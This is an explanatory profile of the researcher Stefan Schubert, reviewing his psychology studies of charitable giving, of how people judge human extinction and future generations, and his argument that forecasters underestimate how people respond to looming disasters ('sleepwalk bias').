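# Stefan Schubert on how people judge human extinction and whether we sleepwalk into disaster

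## Who Stefan Schubert is and what he studies

Stefan Schubert is a Swedish researcher in philosophy and psychology. Most of his work concerns effective altruism, the project and movement of using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. The movement emerged around 2010, and its members work mainly on global poverty and health, animal welfare, and risks that could end humanity. Schubert has worked for its organisations and has also studied, mostly with the psychologist Lucius Caviola, why so few people outside it help others in the way it recommends. He also writes for a wider public about artificial intelligence, social science, and errors of reasoning.

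Two other terms recur in his work, existential risk and longtermism. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, as would a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, but not a nuclear war that killed most people and left survivors who could rebuild. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and counts advanced AI and engineered viruses among the greatest dangers. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists want to reduce existential risk because an existential catastrophe would end humanity's future or permanently diminish it. People who aren't longtermists can also want to reduce it, because extinction would kill everyone now alive.

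### Career

Schubert has a doctorate in philosophy from Lund University in Sweden, according to an author biography from The Portobello Bookshop. He also has a master's degree in political science. As a postdoctoral researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), he combined philosophy with public work on political rationality. He founded the Swedish Network for Evidence-Based Policy and worked with the website ClearerThinking to develop tools for checking the arguments in opinion pieces and political debates, according to *Stefan Schubert*, an older biography on the effective altruism movement's website.

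From LSE he went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. While there, he gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group that was then part of the Centre. By the time the group released it as *Stefan Schubert on why it’s a bad idea to break the rules*, he had moved to the Social Behaviour and Ethics Lab, a moral psychology group at the University of Oxford. He later returned to LSE, where he was a researcher in philosophy and psychology in June 2023, according to his Substack newsletter.

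Schubert's most recent known post is with Effective Altruism Sverige, the Swedish branch of the effective altruism movement. He mentions the job on his profile page at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where he is an affiliated researcher. The page has no date, but on it he describes his 2024 book with Caviola as recent.

### The research with Lucius Caviola

*Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (Schubert and Caviola, 2024) brings together most of what the two have found. They begin by noting that Americans give about $500 billion a year to charity, some 2 per cent of gross domestic product, and that 23 per cent of them volunteer, which simple selfishness cannot explain. Yet most of the money goes to charities that achieve far less with it than the best ones could. Schubert and Caviola define effectiveness as the number of lives saved, or the amount of other good done, with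 a given quantity of resources. Psychologists had mostly studied how much people give, but the two think the choice of recipient matters more, because it is hard to persuade anyone to double a donation, whereas switching to a much better charity can multiply the donation's effect many times over.

In an earlier review, Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021) sorted the influences on giving into epistemic and motivational ones. Some donors have false beliefs about what works, while others know what works but care more about something else. The distinction is useful because information can correct a false belief, but there is no obvious reason it should change a preference.

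The clearest case of a false belief comes from a survey that Schubert and Caviola ran with four colleagues. They asked laypeople in three ways how a highly cost-effective charity for the global poor compares with an average one. Some participants said how much money the average charity would need to save as many lives as the better one could save with $1,000. Others estimated directly how many times more cost-effective the better charity was. A third group estimated how much each charity spends to save a life, and the researchers calculated the ratio. The median ratios were 1.5, 2.0 and 1.6. Experts on global poverty, who answered only the direct question, gave an average estimate of 100.

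If the laypeople were right, a donor who chose at random among poverty charities would still achieve much of the possible benefit, but on the experts' figure the donor would lose nearly all of it. The experts' figure of 100 is also a survey answer, so it reflects what specialists believe, not what particular charities have achieved. But it is consistent with the evidence on medical interventions, where the differences can be even larger. In a 2006 overview, AIDS education for high-risk groups was rated 1,400 times as cost-effective as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS.

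To test how much the false belief mattered, the researchers then asked participants how they would divide $100 between a highly effective charity and an average one. Without further information, 37 per cent gave the whole sum to the better charity, compared with 56 per cent of those who first read the experts' estimate. So ignorance explains part of the pattern, but 44 per cent still split their money after learning that what they gave to the average charity would do about a hundredth as much good.

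Part of what remains is scope neglect, a lack of sensitivity to the size of a problem. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found in 1992 that people offered nearly the same amount to clean up polluted lakes in one region of Ontario as in the entire province. Schubert and Caviola think this happens because someone who considers a single appeal has nothing to compare it with, and already feels so strongly about one death that the feeling can't grow much. They don't regard it as callousness, or even as plain irrationality. People become more sensitive to numbers when they see two options side by side. When Stephan Dickert and colleagues asked participants which principle donations should follow, a large majority preferred aid that rises in proportion to the number of victims, which suggests that scope neglect is a failure to apply a value people already hold.

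Some preferences persist even when people know which option is most effective. Jonathan Berman and colleagues told participants that independent evaluators had rated arthritis research as the most effective of three kinds of medical research, followed by heart disease research and then cancer research. The participants' own donation choices followed the opposite order. They also thought that a private donor should favour cancer research over arthritis research, but that the president of a medical research centre should do the reverse. People evidently understand effectiveness, but they expect it of someone responsible for results and not of donors.

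Whether donors are thereby making a mistake is a moral question. A woman whose father died of cancer may have what philosophers call a pro tanto reason to support cancer research, meaning a reason that counts to some extent but that other reasons can outweigh. The dispute is about how much it weighs against the greater good her money could do elsewhere. Schubert and Caviola give priority to the greater good, and they say they wrote the book from the standpoint that effective altruism is desirable. A reader who gives more weight to personal ties can accept all of their experimental results without calling the behaviour an "obstacle", as they do.

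The same dispute arises over distance. Most people favour those who are near to them in space, time or species. Schubert and Caviola trace this to evolution, because people in small ancestral groups benefited from helping potential allies but not from helping strangers or remote descendants. Caviola, Amanda Geiser and Joshua Lewis asked participants to choose between a charity for present problems such as global poverty and one for future problems such as pandemics and nuclear war. Only 34.5 per cent chose the charity for future problems, but the share rose to 47.5 per cent among participants who had first imagined what a person living 200 years from now would want them to do. The book includes a warning that this is a single study, but a preference that shifts so far after a short exercise is probably not a settled conviction. The 2019 experiments on human extinction, which Schubert and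 Caviola ran with the psychologist Nadira Faber, belong to this part of the programme.

### What might change how people help

The simplest remedy is information. With Jason Nemirow, the two asked participants which charity they would choose if they had $1,000 to give away. None of the 167 people in the control groups named a charity that experts place among the most effective. Another 207 people first read a paragraph about differences between charities, with a link to recommendations from GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Of these, 84 (41 per cent) picked one of the most effective. The effect is large, but the money was hypothetical and participants could click through to a list of recommended charities. The result is better evidence that people will follow a recommendation than that they have begun to compare charities for themselves.

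Another method accommodates donors' preferences instead of trying to change them. Caviola and the psychologist Joshua Greene asked 1,039 Americans to choose between their favourite charity and a highly effective programme that treats parasitic worms. When participants had to pick one, 18 per cent picked the deworming programme. When they could also split the gift evenly, 51 per cent did so, and total donations to the programme rose by 76 per cent. Caviola and Greene then built a donation website, Giving Multiplier, on the same principle, and added matching funds that grow with the share going to the effective charity. By January 2024 it had raised $3 million from nearly 8,000 donations, of which more than $1.8 million went to the recommended charities. These real donations are stronger evidence than the survey answers, although the people who seek out such a site are not a random sample.

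Neither method turns anyone into an effective altruist, and Schubert and Caviola are cautious about how many people could become one. With two colleagues, they identified two traits that predict sympathy for the movement's moral ideas. One is "expansive altruism", a willingness to make sacrifices for others, including distant others, and the other is "effectiveness-focus", a willingness to choose whatever does the most good, even against one's feelings. The traits were only weakly correlated (r = 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match), so few people have both. In a sample of the American public, 14 per cent scored at least 5 out of 7 on both scales, compared with 81 per cent of self-identified effective altruists.

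Moral argument has had mixed success in winning over the rest. In one study, Schubert and Caviola gave participants the principle that one should choose the option that saves more lives. Most agreed with it for drowning children and for a choice between a malaria charity and a less effective HIV charity, but they did not apply it to new cases in which nobody mentioned it. Schubert and Caviola put more hope in social norms. If the movement first recruits people who already find its ideas intuitive, others will have friends and colleagues who think this way, and the pressure to conform may start to help the movement. Their model is same-sex marriage, which 40 per cent of Americans supported in 2009 and two-thirds by 2018. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because injustice within one's own society is far easier to see than harm to the distant poor, animals or future generations.

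### Where he writes

Schubert has long been active on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. His posts there include one from July 2022 on pay within the movement and one from August 2021 on the virtues a practising utilitarian needs. He also comments on other people's posts. In one comment, he said that many people concerned about AI risk had expected governments to be less involved than he thought likely, and linked to his X account, @StefanFSchubert, where he had made the point before.

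His older Substack has posts from May 2023 to August 2024, many of them about how to argue well. In a June 2024 post, Schubert argued that people underrate "epistemic discipline", meaning the basic legwork of good thinking. In others he criticized popular proverbs and the public debate about misinformation.

He now writes a free newsletter, *The Update*, with the tagline "News that shifts your beliefs". Reletter's directory page for the newsletter counts 55 issues and lists it as a daily, although the four latest issues on the page, from spring 2026, came out two or three days apart. Two of the four were mainly about AI. "AI economics needs to be weird" covered recent debates about the technology's future, and the other discussed whether AI will drive humans off social media. A third led with a study in *Nature* that found fast human evolution over the past 10,000 years. In the fourth, Schubert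 corrected two popular statistics, one about how women rate men's looks and the other about how many children have a father they do not know of, and rounded up new research and magazine articles.

He has repeatedly discussed catastrophe in interviews. While he was at Oxford, he discussed the extinction experiments at length in *The Psychology of Existential Risk and Effective Altruism with Stefan Schubert*, an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In a later interview, The Human Podcast's *The Psychology of 'Effective Altruism'*, he explained "sleepwalk bias" and applied it to AI safety.

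Schubert claims that most people want to prevent human extinction but do not find it uniquely bad, meaning that they do not judge the step from near-extinction to extinction to be worse than the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction. He also claims that people who forecast disasters tend to underestimate how far others will go to avoid a bad outcome once they see it coming.

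## How people judge human extinction and the distant future

Schubert's claim about extinction began as a guess by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Few people would dispute that each is worse than the one before, so he asked whether the difference between the first two is greater than the difference between the last two. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and humanity might still have a long and good future. He expected most people to disagree.

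The comparison separates concern about deaths from concern about humanity's future, which usually lead to the same judgment. The step from peace to near-extinction causes 99 times as many deaths as the step from near-extinction to extinction. But only extinction ends humanity's future, so someone who cares mostly about the future will find the second step much worse, and will therefore find extinction uniquely bad.

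### The 2019 experiments

Schubert, Caviola and Faber were the first to test Parfit's guess, in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They report 2,507 lay participants, although the samples they describe add up to 2,485. They replaced "peace", which has pleasant associations, with "no catastrophe", and did not specify the kind of catastrophe. They also lowered the near-extinction death toll to 80 per cent to make it more plausible that humanity could recover.

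Schubert and his colleagues first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. On a seven-point scale, participants felt strongly that it needs to be prevented (an average of 6.01). They also tended to think that reducing the risk deserves funding ahead of other areas of government, such as education and health care (5.43, where 4 means equal importance).

For the main experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,251 British participants into five groups. The control group ranked the three outcomes, and 213 of its 257 members put them in the expected order. Only those 213 then said which difference was greater. Fifty of them, or 23 per cent, found extinction uniquely bad, so Parfit was right that most people would not.

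The other four groups read altered versions. In two of these, the researchers tried to reduce the emotional force of the immediate deaths. One group considered a catastrophe that kills 80 or 100 per cent of the world's zebras. The researchers reasoned that people feel less for an individual zebra than for an individual human but may still care about the species. Another group considered a catastrophe that leaves 80 or 100 per cent of humans sterile. Universal sterility would end humanity without killing anyone.

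In the remaining two versions the deaths stayed the same, and the researchers drew attention to the future instead. They asked one group to consider the long-term consequences and reminded them that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survived, but not if everyone died. Participants could have worked this out for themselves. The researchers told the last group that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression, after a recovery period if 80 per cent had died.

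Schubert and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. They gave only the control and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
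|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Every change raised the figure among the British and American public, but the effect of sterilisation in the American sample was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in some other order, which was 17 per cent of the British control group and 34 per cent of the Oxford one. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a 2018 talk on the early results, Schubert attributed such answers to the noise that online surveys always produce. Some surely are noise, but 22 per cent of the Americans in the opening survey didn't call extinction bad, and a person with that view might sincerely rank the outcomes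 differently. If all the excluded participants count as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British figures drop to 19 per cent for the control version, 39 per cent for the reminder and 67 per cent for utopia, so the share still rises from each version to the next. The Oxford control figure drops from 37 to 24 per cent, which leaves little sign that the students think differently from the public.

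### Do people overlook the future, or not value it?

Most people may reject Parfit's answer because they give it too little thought and overlook the future. Or they may see that extinction would end humanity's future, but not think the loss matters so much. Schubert said in the talk that he would rather find ignorance or pessimism than a deeply held moral conviction, because information can correct the first two.

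The best evidence that people overlook the future is that the reminder added no facts, yet roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. But even after reading that extinction would leave "no future for humanity", half of the British participants and three-fifths of the Americans still thought the step to near-extinction was worse. Unless they read carelessly, they can't have overlooked the future.

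Some of those people may deny that a lost future matters, but the utopia result shows that most participants don't deny it outright. If they did, a description of a splendid future shouldn't have changed their answers. They seem to doubt that just any future is worth so much. The result should be discounted somewhat, however, because the utopia text was far from neutral. It described a long future, an end to war and misery, and a guaranteed recovery, and said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Schubert himself said that the researchers had "hammered home the extreme difference" between the outcomes. Participants could easily have guessed which answer the text favoured. None of the five groups read about a grim future, which would have been a useful check.

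Schubert suspected that pessimism explains much of the control result. In line with this, participants in the opening survey who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse (r = 0.51). But the evidence that people are pessimistic is mixed. Participants in a preliminary study he mentioned in the talk expected the future to be slightly worse than the present, whereas the average answer in the published survey was slightly hopeful (4.48, where 4 means about as good as now). The forum post *Australians are pessimistic about longterm future* describes an Australian poll in which 35 per cent thought life would be worse for humanity in 10,000 years, 20 per cent thought it would be better, and 45 per cent were unsure.

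Participants may also doubt that humanity would recover, which would explain their answers without neglect or a different morality. Those given the control version weren't told that it would. If the population fell by 80 per cent and never grew back, humanity would lose four-fifths of its future as well as four-fifths of the people now alive. The step to near-extinction would then be larger on both counts than the step from there to extinction. A participant could therefore value the future as highly as Parfit did and still give the majority's answer.

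Doubts about recovery are reasonable. In a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden compare three models of how birth rates respond to a sudden loss of population. They summarise the chapter in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), a forum discussion where contributors introduce their chapters. Only one model, the Malthusian, clearly implies recovery from a disaster that kills people but spares buildings and machines. None implies recovery from a disaster that destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion. The reminder in the 2019 experiment stated only that recovery was possible, while the utopia text guaranteed it, so part of the jump between those two versions may come from removing participants' doubts about recovery. Schubert acknowledged this possibility in his talk, but the experiment can't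 measure the effect.

The zebra and sterilisation results suggest that the immediate deaths partly explain people's judgements. When nobody was killed, 53 per cent of the British participants and 71 per cent of the Americans still found the step to near-extinction worse than the step from there to extinction. Sterilisation is an imperfect test, though, because taking away billions of people's ability to have children also seriously harms people now alive.

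Each explanation probably holds for some participants. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schubert called lay views on the subject "relatively unstable". That is the safest reading of the figures, which range from 23 to 77 per cent depending on the wording. He and his colleagues also found that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. They took this as a hint that more people would agree with Parfit if they thought harder. This is weak evidence, because people who do well on such tests may differ in many other ways.

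People committed to reducing existential risk gave Parfit's answer without prompting. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be a key motive for such work, though it could also be a result of doing the work. The researchers recruited this group through the effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups, and Parfit's comparison is familiar enough in those circles that many participants may have seen it before.

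### Valuing future people equally

An objection to the 2019 finding is that other surveys show people valuing future generations as highly as the present one. In *The Long-Term Future: An Attitude Survey*, 403 college-educated Americans gave an average rating of 5.79 out of 7 to the statement that people in the distant future "matter just as much as those alive today". If they meant it, one would expect them to be appalled at the loss of all those future people in an extinction.

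The two findings are compatible, however. Someone can think that future people's interests will count fully if those people exist, without thinking it a loss if they never exist. Many people seem to doubt that it would be a loss. When the same respondents chose between a civilisation of ten billion people per generation and an equally happy one of one billion, the average answer leaned slightly towards the smaller (3.56, where 4 is indifference). Some cited crowding or scarce resources, which the question had ruled out, but 125 of the 403 were indifferent. Likewise, the Americans in the opening survey of 2019 were close to the midpoint (4.45) on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The usual philosophical argument that extinction is uniquely bad assumes that it does, so more people may reject that argument than the utopia result suggests.

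The high rating for equality is also doubtful in itself. Respondents had just read a passage arguing that future generations matter equally, and few people like to say that anyone matters less than others. Agreement fell to 4.25 for a statement about paying five percentage points more in tax to help future generations.

Studies that make people compare or choose find much less equality. *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* reports 15 studies in which participants showed less moral concern for future generations than for present-day groups that already receive little. This held even among people who typically care deeply about future generations. In the six studies in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024), 5,095 Americans chose between saving fewer lives now and more lives later. As the chance of helping the later people fell, participants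 increasingly chose the present lives, especially when the later people were further in the future. It is reasonable to give less weight to an uncertain benefit, but distance in generations also affected participants' choices.

### Time and favouritism

Part of the reason may be that future people are strangers. In *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, Law, Amormino and colleagues tested 5,801 people and found that the tendency to care less about socially distant people predicts judgements about future generations better than impatience does. Schubert, Caviola, Faber and the philosopher Julian Savulescu ran four studies on whether distance in time changes which strangers people prefer. They report them in "Temporal Distance Reduces Ingroup Favoritism", another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, which Schubert summarises in Tremlett's thread.

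In the first study, Americans chose between a national charity for their compatriots and a global charity for whoever needs the money most. The further in the future the beneficiaries lived, the more participants favoured the global charity. They may have doubted that the United States would still exist, so in the second study the researchers told some participants to assume that it would exist 5 or 500 years from now. This reduced the effect somewhat but didn't remove it. The third study extended the result to people's local communities and to their own families and descendants. The fourth found that people who favour compatriots over foreigners also tend to favour present people over future people.

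Schubert explains the pattern by relative distance. Today a compatriot feels much closer than a foreigner, but people living 500 years from now are all so remote that the difference between compatriots and foreigners seems small. Hagenbach and Saucet (2026) found something similar in *Intertemporal Universalism*. Their subjects were more generous to a stranger who took part or was paid today than to one who took part or was paid 6, 12 or 24 months later. When both dates were in the future, the differences largely vanished.

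Schubert wonders whether taking a longer view could make people more cosmopolitan, though he says the results can't establish it. Whether it could depends largely on why the gap between concern for compatriots and foreigners narrows when people think about the future. In *Moral Future-Thinking*, a set of five studies with 1,652 participants, moral concern fell with distance in time, and it fell more for socially close people than for socially distant ones. That suggests people come to treat compatriots and foreigners more alike mainly because they care less about future compatriots, rather than more about foreigners. A choice between two charities can't distinguish between these explanations.

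Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, found in two preregistered studies that people still favour their own group when its members belong to a future generation. In four experiments with 2,407 people, *Promoting prosociality toward future generations by tailoring to group-based social preferences* found that even people who mainly care about their own group will give something up for its future members. This is relevant to anyone who wants to build support for long-term policies.

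### How much priority people give to extinction, and what is known about AI

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, a later paper without Schubert, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans and Chinese between July 2022 and March 2024. In each of three samples, 66 to 70 per cent said that extinction within 100 years would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. This broadly replicates the opening survey of 2019. The researchers did not repeat Parfit's comparison, so they did not test the finding that few people think extinction uniquely bad. But people do recognise the lost future as a reason why extinction would be bad when it is suggested to them. When participants rated a list of such reasons, the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations were among the strongest,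 along with the pain of those who die.

People's priorities also depend on how they are asked. Among 185 Americans, 63 per cent agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. When a different sample of 251 ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

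Low estimates of the danger don't explain that ranking. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and the median Chinese participant at 15 per cent. But the median American said extinction would have to be 30 per cent likely before it became the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40 per cent.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. This lowered the likelihood they required for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent. Yet it barely changed how they weighed extinction risk against issues such as health care and education (0.64, compared with 0.54 in the control group, on a scale from −3 to +3). In another experiment, some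 of the 568 participants took a short course in expected value, which is calculated by multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. Their priorities were almost the same as those of the control group (−0.69 and −0.68).

The researchers think such priorities may be relatively fixed. Their figures give some reason to doubt this, because of the two control groups, surveyed two months apart, one scored above zero and the other below. The samples may have differed, but everyone in the city experiment had also just read a scenario in which the whole world's population dies. That could have changed their answers, much as the wording did in 2019.

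The surveys also complicate the 2019 paper's suggestion that societies may spend so little on preventing extinction partly because the public doesn't find it uniquely bad. The median American in the 2022 survey thought that the world spends 2 per cent of its income on reducing extinction risk and should spend 11 per cent. Public opinion is therefore not an obvious obstacle to more spending, although survey respondents can support it without having to pay for it. Nearly all respondents (92 per cent) also thought humanity could act to reduce the risk at least slightly. Participants in the 2024 sample considered governments the most able to reduce it, followed by companies, and ordinary citizens the least able.

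Schubert and Caviola do not appear to have run a survey on AI risk together. Coleman and colleagues mention advanced AI in some of their questions, but only as one example alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. Their estimates therefore cover extinction from any cause and don't show how likely or how bad people think extinction from AI would be. They recommend comparing general questions with questions about a single cause. Their latest survey dates from March 2024, so it also predates any change in opinion in response to more recent advances in AI.

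## The argument that forecasters underestimate people's response to danger

Schubert thinks forecasters too often expect people to let a disaster happen, an error he calls sleepwalk bias. People can expect this of others even when they want the disaster prevented themselves. He made the case in 2016 in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a short post on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. The term has since appeared in debates about AI.

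Schubert cites Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution. He also cites predictions of environmental disasters and natural resource shortages, and the widespread fear before 2000 of the "Y2K" bug, a flaw in programs that stored only the last two digits of the year. He thinks most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people hadn't worked hard to prevent it, and that the forecasters underestimated this response.

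In an earlier post, *The Argument from Crisis and Pessimism Bias*, he traced pessimism to the combined effect of many separate claims that something is in crisis. In the 2016 argument, a forecaster who describes a threat accurately can still be too gloomy by leaving out what people will do about it.

### Why forecasters would make this mistake

One of the two causes Schubert names is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it. He returned to this in a comment on Tadepalli's *General equilibrium thinking* (2022), a post about people who choose the best action as if nobody else would adjust to it. Schubert added that people also forget that others will adjust to outside events, such as an early sign of danger. He credited the social theorist Jon Elster, who calls the general failing "the younger sibling syndrome". An economist friend of Schubert's remarked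 that economists often make the opposite mistake, because the people in many of their models take the future fully into account.

The other cause is a confusion between predictions and warnings. A prediction is a statement of what will happen given people's likely responses, while a warning is a statement of what will happen unless people act. An engineer who says that a dam will burst may mean that it will burst if nobody repairs it, or that it will burst despite the repairs people are likely to attempt. Schubert thinks speakers often slide between the two meanings, so their statements sound too pessimistic as predictions. But if the engineer expects the repairs to succeed, she has worded her view badly and has not misjudged how people will respond. Some apparent sleepwalk bias may be harmless in this way.

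Schubert also suggests that people may predict a disaster, instead of warning of one, to alarm others into doing more. Everybody knows that people will do something about a serious danger, so listeners can dismiss a warning as describing a situation that won't arise. A prediction that disaster is likely even after everyone's efforts is far more alarming. If people respond by doing more, the prediction becomes self-defeating, because their response makes it less likely to come true.

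He offers no evidence that predictions move people more. They could sometimes move people less, since someone who hears that disaster is likely despite everyone's efforts may conclude that effort is useless. People deciding whether to act need to know how much difference further effort would make, and neither kind of statement gives them that by itself.

### A worked example

A simple formula makes the argument easier to examine. It is an illustration and not Schubert's own. Let q be the risk of disaster if nobody responds, a the chance of a serious response, and e the share of the risk that such a response removes. Then:

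Risk = q(1 − a × e)

Suppose the chance of disaster without a response (q) is 0.5, the chance of a serious response (a) is 0.8, and a serious response would cut the risk by a fraction (e) of 0.75. The warning is 50 per cent, because it assumes no response. The correct prediction is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.75), or 20 per cent. A forecaster with sleepwalk bias, who puts the chance of a serious response at only 0.4, predicts 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.75), or 35 per cent.

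The error equals q × e × the amount by which the forecaster underestimates a. In this example, the error is 15 percentage points. The bias hardly matters when responses do little to reduce the risk. If a serious response would remove only a tenth of the risk, the correct prediction is 46 per cent and the biased one 48 per cent.

It also follows that a failed forecast of doom is not enough to establish sleepwalk bias. Schubert believes the forecaster set a too low, but the forecaster may instead have set q too high. If few important computers would have failed on 1 January 2000 anyway, the Y2K pessimists were wrong about the software, not about how people would respond. Schubert's post contains no evidence that would settle which error was made in any of his examples.

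So far a, the chance of a serious response, has been fixed, but with a self-defeating prediction it depends on the forecast. Suppose a equals whatever risk the forecaster announces, with q and e unchanged. If she announces 50 per cent, the real risk falls to about 31 per cent, so her forecast was too high. If she announces 20 per cent, the real risk is 42.5 per cent, so her forecast was too low. She is right only if she announces about 36 per cent.

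In other cases, no forecast can be right once it is announced. Suppose people ignore any forecast below 30 per cent but have an 80 per cent chance of responding to anything higher. Then the risk is 50 per cent after any low forecast and 20 per cent after any high one. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a follow-up to Schubert's post, compares this to shooting at a target that moves whenever someone fires. It recommends conditional predictions instead, such as a risk of 50 per cent without a serious response and 12.5 per cent with one. Both figures would stay correct however people reacted.

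### When people are likelier to sleepwalk

Readers' comments led Schubert to add a list of conditions to the post in April 2016. He thinks people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster if:

- it arrives too fast for them to react;
- they can't tell whether it will happen, or can't easily observe it, as with the 2008 financial crisis and possibly artificial general intelligence;
- they can see it, but it isn't vivid enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns, as with climate change;
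- conflict prevents a joint response, as in the First World War, or each party leaves the work to others, as with climate change;
- the problem is technically harder than they first thought.

In the formula, most of these lower the chance of a serious response, while technical difficulty lowers the share of the risk that a response removes. Schubert guesses that people expect a similar amount of sleepwalking in every situation, although the real amount varies widely. If so, they are sometimes too optimistic about the response, but more often too pessimistic. This makes the claim more plausible but harder to refute, because an error in either direction is consistent with it. He advises modeling the likely response to each existential risk separately.

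If people who work on existential risk share this bias, Schubert thinks that gives them a reason, though not a decisive one, to worry somewhat less. He wouldn't be surprised if they did share it, since he thinks it is common, but they have also thought about these questions a great deal and may have corrected for it, or even overcorrected. He still doesn't want anyone to relax, because the stakes are enormous, few people work on the problem, and optimistic predictions can also make themselves false. In the example above, the forecaster's announcement of a 20 per cent risk left the public facing more than twice that risk.

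### Disasters that people failed to stop

One commenter on the post answered with a list of examples of "anti-sleepwalk bias". In 1914, diplomats had more than a month to prevent a world war and did not. The crew of the *Titanic* had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats, and the ship's owners had decided to carry too few. Before the 2008 crisis, traders took reckless risks because they assumed the monetary authorities had learned to prevent recessions.

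Schubert replied that his claim is about averages. People do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, but less often than observers think. He also asked whether the commenter was listing disasters that people failed to prevent or wrong predictions that they would prevent them, since only wrong predictions count against him. The distinction is fair, but some of the commenter's examples do involve wrong predictions. The traders of 2008, as the commenter describes them, expected a competent response that never came, and so did anyone who trusted the diplomats in 1914.

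Another reader compared the argument to a "law" proposed by Scott Adams, creator of the comic strip *Dilbert*, that humanity always avoids slow-moving disasters it can see coming. Adams cited the food shortages forecast by Thomas Malthus, nuclear war, the end of oil and the American national debt. Schubert rejected the comparison because Adams makes a claim about how things turn out overall, whereas sleepwalk bias is one consideration among several, and stronger ones might show that people are too optimistic about existential risk on balance.

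Adams's examples are also weak. One commenter noted that Malthus was giving a warning, since he said that food would run out if population grew without limit. Another doubted that people avoided disaster in the Cold War by seeing it coming and finding a way out, since the Soviet Union's peaceful collapse surprised everyone.

Commenters disagreed most about climate change. One considered it a disaster that had happened despite the warnings, and another questioned whether it had happened yet. Later evidence partly supports both sides. Climate researchers long used the scenario RCP8.5, and its successor SSP5-8.5, to represent the high end of future emissions. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) judge emissions that high to be implausible now, because of the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policy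 and recent emission trends. Climate policy is a response to the danger, and the falling cost of renewables is partly a result of that response.

People have also done less to limit warming than the most hopeful scenario required, though more than the gloomiest one assumed. According to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*, preliminary estimates show that warming no longer stays below 1.5°C even in the lowest new scenario, and could still exceed 4°C by 2100 in the highest.

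RCP8.5 was not a prediction either. Eos, a science magazine, reports that its creators intended a "very high baseline emission scenario" for climate modelling. Hausfather, Peters and Forster recount in *On the death of RCP8.5* that when researchers retired it, the American president announced that a United Nations committee had admitted its projections were wrong. He treated a "what if" scenario as a failed forecast, which is close to the confusion Schubert described.

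### Have forecasts of catastrophe run too high?

Examples can't show how common the bias is. A commenter on the 2016 post suggested checking how a representative sample of predictions and warnings turned out, but thought this would be hard. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021), a review of forecasts of climate catastrophe, gives one reason for the difficulty. Apocalyptic forecasts have no earlier cases to compare with, and people only ever observe them failing. The review also found that forecasts that mention uncertainty get less attention online, and that scientists mention uncertainty far more often than others do. Anyone who collects famous predictions of doom will therefore tend to find overconfident ones.

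The response to Covid-19 is the best single example in support of Schubert's argument. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a LessWrong post from 2020, lists early forecasts that proved too gloomy. British behavioural scientists were nearly certain that too few people would comply with a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than they expected. On 1 March, one LessWrong member predicted between 190 and 760 million deaths. Within months, the forecasting organisation Good Judgment put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1 per cent.

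The post attributes these errors to a strong, short-term aversion to danger. Governments planned poorly, but they and their citizens reacted strongly once the threat was close. In the United States, people became careful when cases rose and relaxed when they fell, which kept the number of new infections per case near one. Schubert recognised his own idea in this explanation. When asked whether he had predicted anything, he quoted his economist friend. In a discussion of sleepwalk bias on 9 March, the friend had said that most rich countries would avoid very high mortality, "but only due to drastic measures".

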